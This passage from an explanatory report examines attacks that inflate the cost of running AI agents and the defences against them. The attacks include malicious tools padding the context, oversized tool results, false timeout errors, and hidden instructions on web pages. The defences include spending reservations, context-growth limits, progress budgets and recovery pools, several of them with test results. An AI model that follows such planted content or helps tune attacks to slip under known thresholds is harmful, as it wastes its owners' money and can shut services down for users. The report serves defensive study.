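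Extortion looks harder because the attacker has to convince the victim that the damage will continue, and a warning would prompt the victim to remove the tool, block the page or set a spending cap. The threat would be more credible against a public chatbot that the company had to keep running, particularly if the attacker had many accounts.

The clearest motive in the cases above is irritation. The DN42 members wanted to get rid of an unwelcome agent, and people who hide instructions in their web pages may mainly want to keep AI readers away. Neither group needs to make money from this, and a page costs almost nothing to publish. If more site owners set such traps, an honest user's agent could run up extra costs just by visiting one of their pages.

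### Rare, or just unseen?

Attacks through content and tools may also be more common than they appear, because they are hard to detect. Sysdig's researchers contrast model theft with cryptocurrency mining, which makes a computer's processor work unusually hard. Model theft shows up only as a series of calls, and the number of calls varies widely among ordinary users. A content attack is even harder to spot because the calls come from the victim's own agent and have a plausible purpose.

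Victims who do notice have little reason to tell anyone. A company can cancel the tool and ask the provider for a refund, and the DN42 operator's reduced bill suggests this sometimes works. Security companies that publish reports mostly learn of cases serious enough for a customer to call them, and few customers would pay to investigate a $300 loss.

Large losses are a better test, because a company that lost $100,000 in a day would want to know why. In the investigations that have become public, Google and CrowdStrike traced the losses to stolen credentials. This is fairly good evidence that attacks through content or tools have rarely, if ever, caused losses of that size. It is much weaker evidence about small losses, which an owner could easily mistake for the normal cost of running a popular product.

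## Which defences limit the cost, and what do they break?

A limit prevents a large bill only if it measures what the attack increases. In many of the attacks described so far, the user sends one request, but the context, the output or the number of model calls grows.

Suppose a malicious search tool responds to one user request by offering page after page of results, each 25,000 tokens long. The first model call reads 2,000 tokens, the host keeps every page in the context, and the model writes 500 tokens per call. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the first call costs 3.6 cents and each later call costs 20 cents more than the one before, ignoring caching and the small cost of rereading the model's own output. Twenty calls cost $38.72 and, at 15 seconds each, take five minutes.

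The table shows what the session would cost under six different limits, each used alone.

| Limit | What it bounds | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|
| 10 requests per minute | How often a user can send requests | $38.72 |
| 4,096 output tokens per call | The output charge for one call | $38.72 |
| 100,000 input tokens per call | The input charge for one call | $1.34 |
| 10 model calls per request | The number of charges | $9.36 |
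| 2 minutes per request | The time in which charges can build up | $5.89 |
| $2 per request, checked before each call | The total | $1.34 |

The request limit has no effect because the user sent only one request. Applying it to the agent's model calls would not help either, since the agent makes only four a minute. Li and colleagues likewise point out that an attacker can stay under a commercial service's limit of, say, ten requests a minute by sending expensive requests slowly.

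The context limit works as well as the spending limit here only because the pages are so long. The library loop described earlier adds 200 tokens per call, so under the same context limit it could make 491 calls and read about $200 worth of input. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on agents that test computer systems for weaknesses, recommends separate limits per call, per session and on the number of turns, because setting one does not enforce the others.

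A spending limit also has to include any fees for tools and rented servers, like those behind the DN42 bill.

### Why the check has to come before the call

After four calls, the session has cost $1.34. A host that checks only past spending makes the fifth call, because the total is still below the $2 limit, and ends up at $2.18. A host that also estimates the next call's maximum cost would add 98 cents, 82 for the input and 16 for the longest permitted output. It would refuse the call because the total could reach $2.32.

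The difference is only 84 cents here, but it can be much larger. If a tool returned enough text to fill a one-million-token context, the next call would cost about $8, and a host that checked only past spending might start it with one cent left in the budget. Stopping a call partway through is not a dependable alternative. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) says this would need support from model providers. Khan warns that a program that cancels a reply as it arrives may never receive the provider's final usage report, so the host could underestimate what it has spent.

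The safer method is to reserve money before each call. The host subtracts the most the call could cost from the budget, makes the call, and then returns whatever was not spent. Khan tested a program that does this against five existing systems, using an agent that kept retrying a failed step under a limit of 2 cents. Three of the systems counted steps, and two tracked cost but checked it only after each call. All five overspent in all 30 runs, while Khan's program never did. Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and provide little more evidence than a single run. Khan's program also never overspent in 160 runs with more variation.

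A four-line Python counter that reserved money in the same way did just as well. Khan's more elaborate design is useful mainly when several agents share a budget.

### A budget that the compiler checks

Agents that share a budget and run at the same time can overspend it. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). Each call cost 23 units. All three sub-agents checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 runs.

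A programmer can prevent this by locking the balance while one sub-agent checks it and reserves money. In Khan's design, the programmer can't forget the lock, because code that shares a budget unsafely does not compile. The design uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Code can't copy a budget, and spending from or dividing one replaces it with new ones, so the compiler rejects a program that gives the same budget to two sub-agents. The compiler checks only the ownership of budgets, and the program enforces the spending limit by ordinary subtraction while it runs.

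Reserving money can block work that the budget could have paid for. Khan's program reserved 31 units for each 23-unit call. When it divided a 60-unit budget into 20 units for each of three sub-agents, none could start, although 60 units would have paid for two calls. A locked, shared budget let one sub-agent run, and a divided budget of 100 units let all three run.

Khan's default method typically reserves four to six times what a call costs, so a very small budget can stop legitimate tasks. Asking the provider to count the tokens first makes the estimate nearly exact but adds about one to two seconds to each call.

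Khan says the design is not by itself a defence against attackers. Unusual text could make the estimate too low, and the reservation must also cover any hidden reasoning tokens. The host also relies on the provider's usage reports. In a simulation where the provider reported only half the true usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their limit, by an average of 14% across the test.

The design is also of little use to most current agent projects, which are written in Python. Khan recommends the provider's own spending cap where it is precise enough, because no mistake in the agent's code can bypass it. But such a cap usually covers a whole account, so it can't divide money between the agents in one session.

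### Four limits on the host

Zhang and colleagues combined four limits that the host checks before it sends a tool result back to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. These are the moderate ones:

| What the host limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
| Context growth between calls | 10,000 tokens, or 2,000 if the growth is also more than three times the first input |
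| Repeated calls | 5 tool-using turns in a row, 3 tool calls per turn and 15 tool calls in total |
| Cumulative cost | $0.10 |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks under each of the three settings, and the limits stopped all 123 replays. A replay uses the token counts from an old session to calculate when a limit would have stopped the session, so the attacking tool cannot react. In 25 live attacks, the four limits stopped 23 before the next model call, and a provider's cap on message size stopped the other two.

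With the moderate settings, six sample attacks still cost 0.8 to 12.8 cents each before a limit stopped them. The growth rule stopped 40 of the 41 recorded attacks before any other limit did. Without it, five of the six samples would have cost 10 to 15 cents instead of 0.8 to 2.4 cents.

Attackers can adapt to a threshold once they know or can guess it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with seven constructed sessions, most of which avoided the growth rule. The four limits still stopped all seven, at a cost of up to 10.5 cents each. This slightly exceeds the 10-cent limit because the host compares the limit with money already spent and does not reserve the cost of the next call.

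The remaining cost also adds up across sessions. At 10.5 cents each, 10,000 attacked sessions would cost $1,050, though none would go far over its limit. The owner would need a further limit per user, per day or for the whole application.

### How often do the limits stop honest work?

The moderate growth rule stopped only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs, from 210 tasks on each of five models. But the harmless runs were short, averaging about three turns. Both false alarms were runs that began with a very small input, where even modest growth exceeds three times the starting size.

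Agents that read web pages would probably trigger the rule more often. If the first input has 500 tokens, an average web page of 2,500 tokens would trigger it. A 25,000-token documentation page would trigger it whatever the starting size. The low false-alarm rate therefore applies to tasks like the ones tested, and a research agent would need higher thresholds.

A flat 20,000-token prompt limit caused no false alarms in the same 1,050 runs and stopped all six sample attacks. But it acted after an average of 4.7 turns, compared with 2.3 for a version of the growth rule adjusted to reduce false alarms. By then the attacks had used about 26% of their recorded total, compared with 5% under the growth rule. An owner who can afford a few more cents per attack might prefer the simpler limit.

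The limit on repeated calls did far more harm to legitimate work. The moderate setting stopped all 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps on the sixth turn. The researchers then changed the rule so that a long series of calls counted against the agent only if the context was also growing abnormally. The revised rule stopped none of the 60 tasks, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. An attack that adds little text per call, such as OverServe's status checks, might run longer under the revised rule, leaving the spending limit to stop it. The spending limit also stopped 7 of the 60 legitimate tasks.

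### Paying for verified progress

A fixed spending limit cuts off long, useful tasks as well as attacks. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried raising the limit as the agent made progress. The agent started with a limit of $0.10, which the host raised to $0.13 after seven of the task's ten milestones and to $0.16 after all ten. The host checked the milestones itself, so neither the model nor a tool could raise the limit by claiming progress.

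The main test used 24 harmless tasks on Mistral Small 4, with the other three limits switched off. Each task ran once under each policy, and the order of the policies alternated.

| Result | Fixed $0.10 limit | Limit raised after progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 | 22 |
| Tasks stopped by the spending limit | 9 | 0 |
| Tasks that failed because of a tool | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |

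Most of these tasks cost slightly more than 10 cents, so the fixed limit was too low for many of them. A fixed limit of $0.16 would have given the agent at least as much money as the progress rule at every point, and would probably have done as well. The progress rule's advantage is that it stops an agent making no progress at about 10 cents instead of 16. The test included no attacks, so the researchers did not measure this saving.

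Caching also affected the comparison. Under the fixed limit, 4 of 12 tasks succeeded when it was tested first and 9 of 12 when it was tested second, probably because the provider had already cached some of the text and charged less for it. Under the progress rule, 11 of 12 succeeded in either position. A more generous cache might therefore have removed much of the difference between the two policies.

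In a smaller test on another model, the agent completed 9 of 12 tasks under the progress rule, which stopped none early. When the same runs were replayed under a fixed $0.10 limit, 7 tasks were completed and 2 were stopped early.

Progress budgets suit tasks with steps that software can check, such as updating an order or finding a required record. They would be harder to use for open-ended research, where an agent may read for a long time before it finds anything. An attacker could also wait until the agent had earned the larger budget before wasting it, but the loss would stay close to the final limit.

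### What if the attacker wants the service to stop?

A hard spending limit can let an attacker easily cause an outage. Suppose a company spends at most $500 a day on an agent that anyone can use. If each attacked request costs $38.72, 13 requests use up the day's money and the agent stops working for everyone. Adding a limit of $2 per request raises that number to at least 250, but an attacker sending one request a minute could still use up the money in a little over four hours.

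Token allowances can run out without an attacker. Hale (2026) reports in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* that troops used up their allowances faster than expected.

Raising the limit would keep the service running longer but increase the possible loss. The alternative is to stop an attack from using money that other people or more important tasks need.

#### Separate budgets

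If each user can spend only $5 a day, one account can use no more than 1% of a $500 daily budget. An attacker would need 100 accounts to use it all and stop the service, which is difficult if accounts cost money or require identification, but may be easy on a free public chatbot.

Separate budgets work less well when the attacker controls a tool. If 250 honest users each make one request that uses the tool, and each request reaches the $2 limit, they use up the company's $500 even though no user has gone over $5. The host could also give each tool a budget and disable any tool that exhausts it. But the host would have to work out which calls the tool had caused, and any task that needed the tool would still fail once it was disabled.

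Agents within one task may also need separate budgets. In one of Khan's tests, four sub-agents shared a $0.05 budget and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, because money went to whichever requested it first. Dividing the money equally would protect the slower agents, but it could leave one agent with unused money while another ran out. Ye and Tan's design lets an agent pass parts of its budget to others, provided the parts total no more than the original budget.

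Zhang and colleagues suggest always enforcing the tightest applicable limit. The provider would set a ceiling for the account, the company would divide it between applications, and users could lower the limits on their own tasks but not raise them.

#### Money set aside for important work

Priority levels like those the five agencies recommend keep money available for critical work, but some of that money may go unused. If the company in the example sets aside $100 of its $500, its ordinary work stops at $400.

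A host can also reserve part of a session's budget for reporting, so the agent can at least tell the user what it has found. *Agentic Security* recommends holding back 5% to 10%.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, tested a larger role for such a reserve. Their host divides a task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a single budget, based on what honest runs needed. An agent can't get a new budget by retrying or renaming the subtask. If the budget runs out or the host detects an abnormal loop, the host freezes the subtask. It may then restart the work from a clean record, using a separate pool that all the subtasks share and that holds 10% of the task's total budget. The host allows at most three recovery attempts per task.

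The researchers compared their system, on 127 customer-service and similar tasks, with an agent that followed the same subtasks but had none of the new budgets or recovery rules. Without an attack, both agents completed 76% of the tasks on Qwen3.8-Flash and used almost the same number of tokens. The table compares the two agents on the same model under three kinds of attack. The token counts are for the strongest version of each attack, and the success rates cover all versions.

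| Attack | Tokens per task, undefended | Tokens per task, defended | Defended success with recovery | Defended success without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding kept in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 58% | 21% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 64% | 23% |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 55% | 31% |

The success rates without recovery support the objection to hard limits. The undefended agent completed 57% of its tasks even under the strongest padding attack, while the defended agent without recovery completed only 21% across all strengths of that attack. Strict budgets had turned an attack meant to raise costs into one that stopped the agent from completing most of its tasks.

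The recovery pool repaired much, but not all, of the damage. Under the strongest padding attack, the defended agent with recovery completed 43% of its tasks, 14 percentage points fewer than the undefended agent. At $8 per million tokens without caching, the defence saved about 50 cents per task. Over 100 tasks, the owner would save about $50 but lose 14 completed tasks, a saving of roughly $3.50 per lost task. If a completed task is worth more than that, the defence costs the owner more than it saves.

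The defence was much better value against a very large tool result. It saved about $5.60 per task and lowered the success rate by only three percentage points, or about $187 saved for each lost task. Against the false timeout errors, it saved only about 9 cents per task, but under the strongest version it also completed more tasks, 48% compared with 43%. Whether the same limits are worthwhile or harmful can therefore depend on the attack.

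Chen and colleagues assume that the host can divide the task in advance and check each step against trusted business records. This assumption is realistic for an agent that handles airline bookings, but much less so for one that searches the web to answer an unfamiliar question.

#### Shorter history and fewer tools

Compressing old results makes a fixed budget last longer. In the search session at the start of this section, the $2 limit allows four calls if the host keeps every page in full, and eight if it reduces each page to 500 tokens once the model has read it. The extra calls give an agent doing legitimate work more chance to finish, but a malicious tool also gets more calls before the host stops it. Compression therefore means that a spending limit interrupts less useful work, but the host still needs the limit.

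Chen and colleagues use a stricter form of this. When a subtask ends, their host uses fixed rules to produce a short record of the facts and remaining work, then passes on only that record and discards the conversation. Padding from one subtask therefore doesn't raise the cost of the next. If the necessary facts don't fit in the record, the host has to stop or handle the case separately, because silently cutting the record could remove an instruction or a permission.

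Tool vetting can help the host avoid both the cost and the outage, but the scanners tested on OverServe and LeechHijack missed most or all of the malicious tools. Installing fewer tools is more dependable, because a tool the agent cannot call cannot prolong its work. However, the agent loses the functions those tools would have provided, and it may still read a hostile page through a tool it needs.

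OWASP recommends that an overloaded application keep part of its service running instead of failing completely. An agent near its limit could switch to a cheaper model, stop using optional tools or return a partial answer. This is often better than stopping suddenly, though a customer who needed the full answer still doesn't get it.

### Do developers use these limits?

Zhang and colleagues searched public code for signs of their four kinds of limit. Of the 3,830 repositories for MCP servers and related connection software that contained suitable source code, only 71 (1.9%) showed signs of any. Of these, 67 had one kind, four had two or three, and none had all four.

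The researchers searched for patterns in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go code collected up to 30 March 2026, excluding documentation, tests, examples and third-party dependencies. They then checked samples by hand. All 20 sampled repositories marked as having a safeguard contained one, and the researchers found none in 20 marked as having none. A wider search of another 80 repositories marked as having none found three possible safeguards, but these were general rate limits on requests.

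The figure doesn't mean that 98% of agents lack cost limits, because an MCP server belongs to the tool's supplier, while the host controls what stays in the context and whether the model is called again. A weather tool, for example, usually has no access to the rest of the conversation, the model's price or the amount the user has already spent. Its developer might have no way, and no reason, to set a spending limit for the agent.

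A safeguard in the tool's code would also give little protection if the supplier were the attacker, who could remove it or leave it unused. But a well-protected host can safely use a tool whose repository contains no limits. The scan shows that owners should not expect tools to control the cost for them, but it provides little evidence of how many hosts do so. Even a search of public host software would miss limits that a company set in a private gateway or in its account with the model provider.
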